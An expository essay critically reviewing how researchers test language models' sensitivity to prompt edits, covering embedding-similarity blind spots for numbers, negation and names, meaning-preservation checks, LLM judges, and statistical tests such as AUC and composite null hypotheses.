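Physical quantities avoid the problem of disagreeing raters, because nobody disputes that 2.5 metres is closer to 3 metres than to 7.5 metres. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 embedding models on phrases such as "5 meters", covering length, mass, volume and time. For each phrase, they ranked the others by embedding similarity and compared that ranking with the ranking by physical closeness. They scored the match with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked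 in the wrong order.

The average τ was 0.36, which corresponds to ordering 68 percent of comparisons correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best model reached 0.50. Larger models did no better. The Qwen3 embedding models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 0.38, 0.40 and 0.37.

In both models that Opitz and Michail examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", probably because 2.5 and 7.5 look alike when written. The same held for kilograms, litres and seconds. If the pattern extends to drug doses, tripling a dose from 2.5 to 7.5 would register as a smaller change than rounding it up to 3. The embeddings also separated phrases with the same meaning. A quantity and its equivalent in another unit often had a similarity well below 1, and the smallest Qwen3 model gave "nine liters" a low similarity even to the same quantity written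 with the digit 9.

To check the link to spelling, the researchers drew 50 random decimals and 50 random whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. They compared embedding similarity with numerical closeness and with the number of edits needed to turn one string into another. In 19 of the 24 models, embedding similarity tracked string similarity more closely than numerical closeness. For Google's EmbeddingGemma, τ was 0.52 with string similarity and 0.03 with numerical closeness. All these phrases and numbers were tested without surrounding text. In a real response, that text might change the pattern, but it would also add many words that stay the same when the number changes.

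### Negation, obligation and names

Negation reverses a claim with very little change to the text. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which receive similar embeddings. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), which compares fields taken from medical reports, warns of the same problem with "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour". The sentences in each pair share nearly all their other words, which alone could keep the similarity high, so these examples do not show that embeddings ignore the negating word.

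Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated wording from meaning by writing four variants of each of 20 short statements or instructions. Two variants kept the original decision and two reversed it, with one of each two staying close to the original wording. Frias then measured the similarity between each original and its variants, 80 pairs in all, with nine configurations of embedding models. Each configuration's score was the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same decision had a higher similarity than one with opposite decisions, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The configurations scored between 0.440 and 0.815 at telling the same decision from the opposite one when wording was matched, and between 0.975 and 1 at telling close wording from distant wording.

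People do not normally control word overlap when they write. In Frias's collection, a natural reversal shared about 72 percent of its words with the original, while a full restatement shared about 6 percent. When Frias compared these two kinds directly, every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every faithful restatement in 13 of 18 comparisons. Frias points out that this result exaggerates how poorly embeddings detect reversals, because the two strongest configurations scored between 0.79 and 0.90 at telling reversals from paraphrases with equal overlap. The collection is also small, and one person labelled it. But comparing texts with unequal overlap is realistic for a perturbation test, since nobody controls how much wording two sampled responses share.

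Embedding distance detected some subtler edits less well than negations. In a separate set of instructions, Frias made three kinds of edit that would matter to an auditor of medical advice: changing "must" to "should", altering quantities and adding negations. Frias then used one embedding model to compare the edited instructions with faithful rewrites. Every instruction weakened from "must" to "should" was rated more similar to the original than every faithful rewrite, which gives a score of 0, where chance is 0.5. In a second set, which a separate session wrote without seeing the first, the score for this edit was 0.125. Altered quantities scored 0.160 and 0.067 in the two sets, while negations came close to chance at 0.433 and 0.442. One reversal, from withholding a study drug to administering it, had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original.

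Names can cause errors in both directions. "Switch the patient from warfarin to apixaban" and "Switch the patient from apixaban to warfarin" contain the same words but give opposite instructions. Frias cites PAWS, a 2019 dataset of sentence pairs with scrambled words, as evidence that models fail on pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning until developers train them on such pairs.

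Changing a patient's name can also create distance between answers that give the same advice. In Rauba and colleagues' sample answers, GPT models repeatedly call the patient John because the prompt does. If a tester changes John to Ahmed, the answers will contain "Ahmed", and their embeddings may shift slightly in a consistent way even if every recommendation is identical. Li and colleagues suggest replacing names with placeholders before computing embeddings. This is sensible when the name should not matter, but it would hide a swap of two drugs if the software masked drug names too.

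Fine-tuning can reduce some of these errors. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* describes fine-tuning an embedding model on groups of sentences that a language model wrote to contrast negated, hedged and plain claims. These groups supply the contradictions that ordinary training batches lack, but only for negation and hedging.

### One changed word in a long response

Many embedding models average the vectors they compute for individual tokens. If one token out of 200 changes, the change in its vector is divided by 200 in the average, although the vectors of neighbouring tokens may shift too. A one-word reversal of meaning that noticeably changes the embedding of a five-word sentence may therefore barely change the embedding of a page of advice.

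*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using a long sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98. This is a single pair with one embedding model, but it shows that a negated pair can score as more similar than a near-paraphrase, even when no numbers or names change.

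In *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026) ran a larger test with 500 excerpts from *Dracula* and *The Hacker Crackdown*, averaging 46 words each. They replaced one, two or three words with synonyms or with random words. They then averaged each excerpt's token vectors and measured the cosine similarity between the original and edited versions. Synonyms and random words gave almost identical scores. For one-word edits, the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores was only 0.00006. Using the final token's vector instead separated them no better.

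The paper proposes a different measure, which takes the largest distance between two texts' token vectors before the language model has processed the context and divides it by the largest distance afterwards. This ratio clearly separated synonym replacements from random-word replacements at all three levels of editing. But it requires access to the model's internal vectors and two texts of the same length in tokens, so it cannot compare freely sampled responses. The vectors tested also came from a GPT-style language model, and vectors from a contrastively trained model might have separated the edits better. The edits are a rough stand-in for a change of claim, because random words mostly produce nonsense, as when "Police treasure good relations" became "Police treasure than relations".

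Embedding models also accept only a limited number of tokens. The popular all-MiniLM-L6-v2 cuts off input after 256 tokens by default, so a new recommendation at the end of a long response could leave the embedding unchanged. OpenAI's ada-002 accepts about 8,000 tokens, so truncation is unlikely to be a problem for Rauba and colleagues' main results.

A permutation test with enough responses can detect a small movement in the embeddings if it is consistent. For example, if the changed prompt reverses the same recommendation in every response, the embeddings may all move slightly in the same direction. The p-value could then be low while ω stayed small, and a tester who ranked perturbations by ω could place a reversal of the advice below a harmless change of vocabulary.

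### Whether cosine similarity is to blame

The influential paper *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) attributed the problem to cosine similarity itself. It studied simple recommendation models, which predict a user's interest in an item by multiplying the matching entries of the user's list of numbers and the item's list, then adding the products. Multiplying the first entry of every user's list by 10 and dividing the first entry of every item's list by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but it can change the cosine similarity between items. For example, two items with the lists (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.80. After the change, their lists are (0.2, 1) and (0.1, 2), and their cosine similarity is 0.99.

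Steck and colleagues proved that one common way of training such models allows this rescaling, which makes the resulting cosine similarities arbitrary. In an extreme case, the similarity between any two different items can be 0. Another common method doesn't allow the rescaling, so its similarities are unique, though not necessarily good. The proofs cover only linear models, and the experiment used simulated data, but the researchers expected deep networks to have similar or larger problems.

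One of their remedies was to train on cosine similarity directly, as contrastive training of text embeddings usually does. Rescaling an entry would then change the loss, so entries can no longer be rescaled freely. Opitz and Michail cite later work by Huber and Opitz (2026), which found that the original similarity function of contrastively trained models was already close to optimal. The argument is still a good reason not to apply cosine similarity to any list of numbers taken from a network, but it is a weaker objection to perturbation tests that use a modern text embedding.

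An embedding could still contain the right information even if cosine similarity misses it. Opitz and Michail tested this possibility for quantities using a linear probe, a simple regression that learns how much weight to give each entry of the embedding. They trained it on some pairs of measurements and tested it on others. The average τ rose only from 0.33 to 0.36. The largest gain for any model was 0.12, τ fell for five models, and no model exceeded 0.52. If cosine similarity had merely given the useful entries too little weight, the probe should have done much better. A more flexible method might find information that a linear probe cannot, but that would not help a perturbation test based on cosine similarity.

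Information about negation may be easier to recover than information about numbers. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines models that embed texts and images in one shared space. Adding "not" to a phrase moved its embedding by 31 percent of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. The embedding contained the negation, and the failure arose when the similarity score reduced the comparison to a single value. Text-only embedding models may behave differently, but the contrast with numbers suggests that changing the similarity function could fix only some errors.

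### What swapping the embedding shows

Rauba and colleagues repeated their persona experiment with four embedding models: Ada (ada-002), Jasper, Stella and Kalm. The Ada results are identical to those for GPT-3.5 in their main experiment. The table gives ω, with an asterisk where p < 0.05.

| Persona | Ada | Jasper | Stella | Kalm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.21 | 0.07* | 0.07* | 0.03* |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.03* | 0.03* | 0.02* |
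| Medical practitioner | 0.19 | 0.05* | 0.04* | 0.02* |
| Medical supervisor | 0.17 | 0.09* | 0.08* | 0.05* |
| Comedian | 0.24 | 0.36* | 0.31* | 0.23* |
| Robot from the future | 0.26* | 0.04* | 0.04* | 0.05* |
| NeurIPS reviewer | 0.28* | 0.14* | 0.13* | 0.13* |
| Child | 0.33* | 0.48* | 0.41* | 0.35* |

No medical role has a significant effect with Ada, but every medical role does with each of the other three, at ω values between 0.02 and 0.09. An ω of 0.21 is compatible with chance under Ada, while 0.02 is significant under Kalm, so ω values in different columns are not on the same scale.

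The researchers instead emphasise the rankings, writing that the child and the comedian consistently produce the largest effects. They conclude that the method captures "genuine semantic shifts rather than artifacts of specific embedding implementations". The child does come first in every column, but the comedian comes second with Jasper, Stella and Kalm and fourth with Ada, where its effect is not significant. The robot ranks among the medical roles with all three alternatives, and with Jasper and Stella its ω is at most half the medical supervisor's.

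Across all eight roles, the rankings from Jasper, Stella and Kalm correlate with one another at 0.88 or more. Jasper's developers built it on Stella, so a close match between those two is expected. Ada's ranking correlates with the other three at only 0.50 to 0.72.

The agreement rules out the explanation that the child's large effect is a quirk of a single embedding model, but it doesn't rule out a weakness that the models share. There is good evidence of shared weaknesses. Opitz and Michail found poor handling of quantities in all 24 models they tested, old and new. Qiu and colleagues repeated their analysis of 500 pairs with two further embedding models, Jina and QZhou, and found much the same pattern in all three. Similarity correlated with shared wording and grammar and had little relation to headers, lists or length. If an answer in a child's voice uses short words and simple sentences,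 all these models would probably place it far from an ordinary answer, even if the treatment stayed the same.

BLEU, which ignores meaning, also ranks the child and the comedian highest. Its ranking of the eight roles correlates with those of the four embeddings at 0.38 to 0.63, only slightly below Ada's agreement with the other embeddings. Eight roles are too few for precise correlations, and the embeddings sometimes differ from BLEU. For example, the nurse ranks third by BLEU but last with Jasper. Still, we would expect a stable ranking with the child on top whether the roles changed the meaning or only the vocabulary and tone.

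The medical roles produce significant results with all three alternative embeddings, as they did with the energy distances, and this undercuts the researchers' reading. If a significant result shows a shift in meaning, then "Act as a doctor" changes the meaning of the advice, but if phrasing alone can produce a significant result, the results for the child and the comedian do not show a shift in meaning either. Deciding between these readings would require comparing answers that give the same advice in different voices with answers that give different advice in the same voice.

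## Knowing how the prompt's meaning changed and what should follow

Even with a perfect embedding, a distance between two sets of responses would be hard to interpret on its own. Suppose adding a detail about a patient gives an ω of 0.30. The model may have used the new information sensibly, or it may have reacted to an irrelevant change of wording. To tell which, the tester needs to know how the edit changed the prompt's meaning and how the advice should have changed as a result.

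### Three ways to check what an edit did

A tester can choose an edit that cannot change the meaning, check that the correct answer stays the same, or ask people or a language model (an "LLM judge") to compare the two prompts.

The safest way to edit a prompt without changing its meaning is to leave the words as they are. In *Brittlebench*, a study of how prompt edits affect benchmark scores, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added five quotation marks to each end of a question. No reader would think the question had changed, but the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on six multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 43.5 to 21.9 percent. A shift in the responses therefore does not by itself show that the prompt's meaning changed.

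Edits to the words themselves are more likely to change the meaning. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) tried to preserve meaning by replacing a word only with one of its ten nearest neighbours in a translation model's embedding space. In one case, this turned the French for "Why do this?" into something like "Interrogate do this?" Tran (2026) points out in *perturber*, a software library of 68 edits for testing language models, that even dropping apostrophes can produce a different word, as when "it's" becomes "its".

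If a question has a correct answer, the tester can use it to judge whether an edit preserved the prompt's meaning. Romanou and colleagues count an edit as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains the information needed to reach it. This works well for multiple-choice questions, but many requests for advice have no single correct answer. The criterion can also miss a change in meaning. For example, a guideline may recommend the same drug at 60 and at 75, so changing the patient's age from 60 to 75 would not change the correct answer, even though the prompt now describes a different patient.

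Raters can compare any two prompts, but they may differ in what they count as the same meaning. Romanou and colleagues include personas among their meaning-preserving edits because a persona does not change which option is correct. The LLM judge in Tran's study gave low same-meaning scores to edits that put a persona or an emotional appeal before the text, and Tran considers this reasonable. Adding "Act as a comedian" therefore preserves the meaning if only the correct answer counts, but it is a new instruction if the whole message counts. The tester has to choose a standard before calling a change in the responses a fault.

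### How reliable the checks are

Romanou and colleagues checked the four edits they thought most likely to damage a question: typos, deleted stop words (common words such as "of"), merged words and split words. For each edit, GPT-5 judged 100 pairs of original and edited questions from each of six benchmarks, or 2,400 pairs in total. It found that the edit had removed or changed crucial information in only five pairs, so the researchers reported a preservation rate of 99.8 percent. The failures involved words or symbols that the question's logic depended on. For example, splitting "greater than" can obscure a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" can make the relation between two quantities ambiguous. According to the paper's main text, GPT-5 checked every kind of edit, but the detailed figures cover only these four.

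Three experts also labelled 35 pairs for each combination of edit and benchmark, 840 pairs in all. They agreed with one another 89.2 percent of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.833, and with the judge 94.0 percent of the time. The agreement with the judge is hard to reconcile with a preservation rate of 99.8 percent, which means the judge flagged only 0.2 percent of the pairs as damaged. Unless the experts' sample happened to contain many more damaged questions, they must have flagged about 6 percent, some thirty times the judge's rate, and the judge must have passed nearly all of those pairs.

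The discrepancy affects what we can conclude about the models. Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy when each word had a 50 percent chance of receiving a typo. If the typos damaged only 0.2 percent of the questions, almost all of that loss reflects the model's sensitivity to spelling, but if they damaged 6 percent, the damage could explain much of the loss.

The evidence for paraphrases is better. GPT-4o wrote them, and three annotators scored their quality from 1 to 5. About 98 percent of the scores were 4 or 5. The researchers mixed in deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5 percent of the items, to check that the annotators used the whole scale. GPT-4o also scored its own paraphrases. Its score matched the rounded human average for 83.3 percent of items, but its rank correlation with the human scores was only 0.447, partly because so few scores fell below 4.

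Accuracy on the paraphrased questions is a further check on whether they kept the information needed to answer. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points, which would be surprising if many paraphrases had left out necessary information. GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost between 4.6 and 5.7 points on the same kinds of paraphrase, probably because it is sensitive to wording. This check doesn't help with typos, because they lowered every model's score by several points.

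Romanou and colleagues also report an average cosine similarity of 0.962 between the original questions and their edited versions, excluding paraphrases, and take this as further support. But Frias's reversed instruction about a study drug scored about as high, so a similarity this high does not rule out a change of meaning.

Tran used an LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, to compare 313 pairs of texts three times each, and reports no human ratings. Tran also measured edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled for length. Without this measure, a high same-meaning rate might only show that the edits had barely changed the text. The same-meaning rate was 1.00 for edits to layout, padding and conventions such as quotation-mark style, and 0.74 for edits to words. It averaged 0.67 over all the edits that Tran intended to preserve meaning, and 0.15 over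 edits that deliberately changed the content, for instance by hiding extra instructions in the text.

The judge can therefore tell the two groups apart, but a tester should not assume that an edit preserves meaning just because a library lists it as meaning-preserving. The 313 pairs came from only six input texts, too few to certify any particular edit. The judge's standards are also questionable, since it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

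Edits that pass such checks can still change a model's answer. One model correctly chose "flexible" when asked "What best describes skin?", but chose "brittle" when the question was misspelled as "Whaft best describeSS skin?". Replacing words with commonly confused ones, such as "of" with "off", changed about fifty of each model's answers to 1,172 questions. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point because new errors and accidental corrections nearly cancelled out.

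Romanou and colleagues tried to measure how much of the variation in correctness comes from edits and how much from the difficulty of the questions. For most of the open-weight models, edits accounted for roughly half. They ran each version of a question only once, so any randomness in the model's answers counts as an effect of the edits, and they treat their estimate of the edits' share as an upper bound.

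### Separating a change of meaning from a change of wording

An edit that changes meaning also changes wording, so it is a compound treatment in Yang and colleagues' sense. To find out which change the model reacted to, testers usually add a control edit that changes the wording by a similar amount without changing anything relevant.

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, ran into this problem when studying how models represent multiple-choice prompts internally. Each layer of a model holds a list of D numbers for every token. Eliasof measured how these lists vary together, using the covariance of each pair of tokens i and j:

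C(i, j) = (1/D) Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(hⱼ − h̄)

The sum runs over the D numbers in each list, and h̄ is the average of the corresponding number over all tokens in the prompt. Eliasof used this map to calculate how strongly different answer options were associated with one another, relative to the association within each option.

Meaning-changing edits lowered this ratio more than matched superficial edits did. But rewrites with the same meaning also moved the internal geometry "strongly and sometimes more than meaning-changing edits", so Eliasof concludes that the comparison does not isolate meaning. Without the rewrites, a reader could easily have taken the lower ratio as a response to meaning.

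A stricter comparison gave a clearer result. One prompt contained "Alice is left of Bob. Who is on the left?", with Alice and Bob as the options. The meaning-changing edit replaced "left of" with "right of", which makes Bob the correct answer. The control edit renamed Alice and Bob as Clara and David throughout. All versions had the same total number of tokens and the same number in each option. In 30 such comparisons with the model Pythia-2.8B and 20 with Qwen2.5-7B, reversing the relation changed the internal geometry more than renaming the people did.

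The control is demanding because renaming changes four words in this example, while the reversal changes only one. However, the measure separates the correct option from the wrong one, and the reversal swaps those labels, so part of the measured change comes from the relabelling. The result also concerns the model's internal representation, which may change without affecting its responses.

The same design suits a perturbation test. Suppose a prompt describes a man who "has diabetes and plays tennis". The tester could replace "diabetes" with "asthma" in one version and "tennis" with "cricket" in another, then compare each version with the original. If ω is about as large when the sport changes as when the disease changes, the test is not evidence that the model reacted to the medical information.

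Even when the edits to the prompt are matched, comparing the responses may be unfair. The model will probably mention asthma in its advice and leave out cricket, so the asthma edit can move the embeddings merely because the responses repeat the word. Changing the patient's name would be a useful additional control, since responses often repeat names too.

### Why the responses need not change in proportion

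It seems natural to expect small changes in a prompt to produce small changes in the responses. A well-known version of this idea comes from research on fairness. Dwork and colleagues, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), proposed that a decision system should treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here M(x) is the distribution of outcomes for person x, D measures the difference between two such distributions, and d measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision. To apply the rule to prompts, we can let d measure the change in the prompt's meaning and D the change in the responses.

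The inequality limits how much a model's output can change when the prompt changes, but it doesn't require any change. A model that gave every patient identical advice would satisfy it, even if one of them had just developed diabetes. The inequality can therefore identify a model whose answers change too much, but not one whose answers fail to change when they should.

Michel and colleagues compare the two sides directly. They studied attacks on translation models, meaning edits designed to make the translation worse, and argued that an attack reveals a fault only if it preserves the meaning of the source text. Otherwise, replacing "adversarial" with "friendly" in "he's very adversarial" would count as a successful attack just because the translation changed. They measured how much of its similarity to a human translation the model's output lost:

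d_tgt = [s(y, y_M) − s(y, ŷ_M)] / s(y, y_M)

In this formula, y is the human translation of the original sentence, y_M is the model's translation of it, and ŷ_M is the model's translation of the edited sentence. If the similarity does not fall, d_tgt is 0. The researchers then added s_src, the similarity between the original and edited source sentences:

S = s_src + d_tgt

A value of S above 1 means the translation lost more than the source did. In one example, typos in three words of a French sentence left a source similarity of 0.81, but the translation shrank to the two words "de plus", a loss of 0.84, so S was 0.81 + 0.84 = 1.65. Another set of typos left a source similarity of 0.54 and did not make the translation worse, so S was 0.54.

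These scores come from chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters two texts share. For 900 pairs of French sentences, chrF had a correlation of 0.586 with human ratings of how similar the sentences were in meaning, compared with 0.415 for BLEU. But chrF still only compares spelling, so inserting "not" into a long sentence would hardly lower the score.

This matters less for translation, because a correct translation should change about as much as its source. If someone inserts "not" in the French, the English should gain a "not" as well. Medical advice doesn't have to change in proportion to the prompt. Adding "not" to a description of a patient's allergies might leave s_src at 0.98 but rightly replace most of the advice, giving a d_tgt of 0.90. S would then be 1.88, higher than for the ruined French translation, even though the model responded correctly.

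Extensive rewording causes the opposite problem. The rewrites that language models produced for Tran had a median edit distance of up to 0.52, so roughly half the text could change while the request stayed the same. A rule based on how much the wording changed would allow a large shift in the advice when there should be none.

Measuring the change in the prompt by its meaning would fix both examples, but not the general problem. A guideline might recommend a statin for anyone whose ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke is at least 10 percent. Of two nearly identical patients with risks of 9.9 and 10.1 percent, only the second should then receive a statin. Patients with risks of 15 and 35 percent should both receive one, even though they differ a great deal.

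Dwork and colleagues let the distance d depend on the task, so a tester could define patients on opposite sides of the threshold as far apart. But to do that, the tester must already know which changes should alter the advice, and it is simpler to write those expectations down.

### Fixing the expected result in advance

Rauba and colleagues take this approach in an experiment on cardiovascular disease. They generated descriptions of varied patients and asked language models for recommendations based on guidelines from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. The recommendation should stay the same under control perturbations, such as a change of name, but change under target perturbations, such as a change in cholesterol or diabetes status that moves the patient to a different risk level.

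For each perturbation, the researchers ran the permutation test and recorded a change if the p-value was below a threshold α. They then calculated two rates:

FPR(α) = number of control perturbations with p < α / number of control perturbations

TPR(α) = number of target perturbations with p < α / number of target perturbations

Suppose four control perturbations give p-values of 0.02, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, and four target perturbations give 0.001, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.40. With α at 0.05, the false-positive rate (FPR) is 1/4 and the true-positive rate (TPR) is 3/4. Lowering α to 0.015 removes the false positive but also misses one of the targets detected before.

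Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every α gives a curve, and the area under it summarises the trade-off:

AUC = ∫ TPR d(FPR)

The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen target perturbation has a lower p-value than a randomly chosen control, with ties counting as half. In the example, the target has the lower p-value in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the area is 0.81. A model with an area of 1 separates the two groups perfectly, and one with an area of 0.5 does no better than chance.

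The best model depended on how many false positives the user would accept. Rauba and colleagues would choose Phi-3 (2024) at a false-positive rate of 1 percent and Mistral-7B (2023) at 5 percent. Both are small models. Measuring such low rates requires many control perturbations, because with fewer than 100, the rate can be at most 1 percent only if there are no false positives.

Rauba and colleagues say the area has no meaningful interpretation on its own and recommend using it only to compare models or systems. One reason is that the area depends on which perturbations the tester chooses. Moving cholesterol from very low to very high makes the targets easy to detect and raises the area, while changes that barely cross a risk threshold lower it.

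The area also depends on the number of responses. Suppose every edit, including a change of name, slightly changes the model's phrasing and, with it, the embeddings. With enough responses, every p-value will reach the smallest value the permutation test can produce. All the pairs are then tied and the area is 0.5, even if the model gives every patient perfect advice.

The names of the two rates can also mislead. If a model changes its advice when the patient's name changes, the test is right to detect it, and the "false positive" is a fault in the model. A rejection is the test's error only when the control leaves the output distribution completely unchanged, and in that case such errors occur at a rate of about α. A missed target can mean that the model ignored the patient's diabetes, or that it changed its advice in a way ω cannot detect, as with the even split between surgery and radiation.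 A detected target shows only that the responses changed, and the new recommendation may still be wrong.

The tester's expectations can also be wrong, even for a change as simple as a name. Changing "John" to "Ahmed" is a fair control only if the prompt gives the patient's sex and ethnicity and both stay the same. Otherwise, a model might reasonably infer either from the name, and QRISK3, the risk calculator that NICE recommends, uses both. The tester should settle such questions before seeing any results, since it is tempting afterwards to decide that a control that gave an awkward result was really a target.

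### Attributing a shift to individual words

A tester may also want to know which words in a prompt the responses depend on. In their companion paper, Rauba and colleagues define the sensitivity to a token t as the shift in the output distribution divided by the size of the change to the token:

sensitivity(t) = lim ω(S(x), S(x with t + δ)) / ‖δ‖

S(x) is the output distribution for prompt x, and the change δ approaches zero in the limit. Words cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts, so the method replaces each word with its nearest neighbours in an embedding space. It samples responses for every replacement, calculates the energy distance between these and the original responses, and averages the results over the neighbours and over repeated uses of the word. The tester can then shade each word in the prompt by its average distance.

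For a legal contract, "agreement", "California" and "AI software" had high scores, while "product" and "governed" had low ones. Rauba and colleagues say this confirms that the model focuses on the critical terms. In a medical prompt, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, which they interpret as stability. The scores alone don't establish either conclusion, because there is no independent record of which words should have mattered, and the lack of significance may only mean that there were too few responses.

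A score also depends on which word replaces the original. If the nearest neighbour of "diabetes" is "diabetic", the meaning hardly changes and a low score is appropriate. If it is "hypertension", the prompt describes a different disease and a high score may reflect good medical judgement. The definition divides by ‖δ‖ to adjust for the size of the change, but the procedure as described averages the energy distances without that division. Even with the division, a small distance between word embeddings would not guarantee a small change in meaning.

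Averaging p-values across replacements can hide an effect. If one replacement gives a p-value of 0.001 and another gives 0.80, the average is about 0.40, although the first is strong evidence of a shift. Repetition in the prompt can also hide an effect. Suppose a prompt mentions "type 2 diabetes" in one sentence and "his diabetes" in the next. The method changes one occurrence at a time, so the model can still learn of the disease from the other, and "diabetes" can score low even if the advice depends on it.

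The rankings differ greatly between models. Rank correlations between seven models' word scores on the medical prompt ranged from −0.07 to 0.44 and averaged 0.15. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the method detects real differences in what the models respond to. They give GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as an example of closer agreement, but the correlation between those two was only 0.14. Noisy scores would also produce low correlations. Scoring the same model twice with fresh responses would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

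A tester also cannot divide the total effect of an edit among its words by scoring each replacement separately, because those scores need not add up to the score for the whole edit. With the cosine energy distance, each score is the squared length of the shift in the average embedding. If two replacements each shift the average by the same vector v, and their effects add, making both gives a score of ‖2v‖², which is twice the sum of the separate scores. If one shifts it by v and the other by −v, the combined score is zero.

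## Testing against a set of prompts that mean the same

Edits that no reader would notice can change how often a model gives a particular answer. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm asked Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024) whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. The estimated rate of "yes" was 0.870 when they wrote his name as "RA Fisher" and 0.948 when they wrote "R.A. Fisher". A caption in the paper gives the second question a slightly different ending, "Was he a great man?", so the dots may not account for the whole gap.

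The researchers collected 168,700 responses to each version, and a test of whether the two rates are equal gave a p-value of practically zero. The same test would usually have missed the gap with 40 responses to each version, but with 168,700 it would almost always detect a gap of even half a percentage point.

Two prompts that differ by a single character give the model different tokens to process, so the resulting probabilities would match exactly only by coincidence. The null hypothesis of equal output distributions is therefore nearly always false, and a test that can detect any difference will reject it given enough responses. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) makes the same point about statistical models in general, which never fit their data perfectly.

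Acharyya and colleagues therefore separate statistical significance from operational significance. The gap between "RA" and "R.A." is statistically significant because chance cannot explain it. It is not operationally significant if the user treats the two questions as the same and does not want the test to report a difference. Such a gap can still matter. If "yes" meant "recommend surgery", the dots would change the advice for 78 patients in every 1,000, and an auditor would want to know. The gap is harmless only when the tester wants to know whether a new prompt changes the answers by more than punctuation does.

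### How often a rewording counts as a change

In the 2024 version of their method, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a question and several paraphrases of it, then counted how many paraphrases gave a p-value below 0.05. They repeated this with five random seeds. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Share of paraphrases flagged | ω |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.05 (0.06) | 0.22 (0.04) |
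| Phi-3-mini | 0.10 (0.05) | 0.23 (0.03) |
| GPT-4 | 0.15 (0.30) | 0.23 (0.06) |
| GPT-2 | 0.18 (0.22) | 0.27 (0.08) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 (0.11) | 0.27 (0.01) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.30 (0.30) | 0.25 (0.05) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.33 (0.22) | 0.26 (0.07) |
| SmolLM-135M | 0.35 (0.24) | 0.25 (0.03) |
| MagicPrompt | 0.45 (0.23) | 0.29 (0.05) |

The rates don't fit the researchers' claim of a clear trend towards greater robustness in more advanced models. GPT-4's rate is three times GPT-3.5's, and GPT-2, from 2019, has a lower rate than Llama 3.1 8B. The standard deviations are also too large to rank the models. GPT-4's figures are what we would get if one seed flagged three quarters of the paraphrases and the other four flagged none.

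GPT-3.5's rate is no higher than the 5 percent expected by chance. The other rates may be inflated, because this version of the method shuffles similarities instead of responses.

Benchmarks provide better evidence. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, reworded the questions of three benchmarks in two ways and tested 23 models. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by an average of 7.72 percentage points. Changing the sentence structure, for instance from active to passive, lowered it by 1.64 points.

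Some of the synonyms probably changed the meaning. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", which isn't the name of Maslow's theory. Larger models tended to lose more accuracy on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of size). That could mean they rely more on wording, but a model that had learned the theory's name also had more accuracy to lose than a small model that was guessing.

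The same study shows how much statistical significance depends on the amount of data. Rearranged sentences lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on MMLU, which has 15,858 questions, by 1.6 points (p < 0.001). They also lowered GPT-OSS-120b's exact-match score on a reading test by 1.6 points, but that test had only 1,000 questions and the drop was not significant.

### A null hypothesis with many prompts

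Acharyya and colleagues change the null hypothesis so that it allows for harmless variation. The user first defines a set Q₀ of prompts that count as equivalent to the original. The new prompt's output distribution F′ then has to differ from the distribution F of every prompt in the set:

H₀: min d(F′, F) = 0

H₁: min d(F′, F) > 0

Here d is a distance between distributions, and the minimum is over all the prompts in Q₀. The null hypothesis is composite because many distributions satisfy it. It only requires "R.A. Fisher" to behave like some member of the set, whereas the simple null hypothesis requires it to match "RA Fisher" exactly.

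The theory covers questions with two possible answers, so a single number, the probability of "yes", describes each distribution. The tester draws m prompts at random from Q₀, collects r responses to each of them and to the new prompt, and estimates the rates. The test statistic is the smallest gap between the new prompt's estimated rate p̂′ and any of the others:

T = min |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|

The test rejects the null hypothesis if T exceeds a threshold ε. Suppose three equivalent prompts have estimated rates of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.95, and ε is 0.05. A new prompt with a rate of 0.93 is 0.02 from the nearest of these, so the test does not reject. If its rate were 0.70, the distance would be 0.16 and the test would reject.

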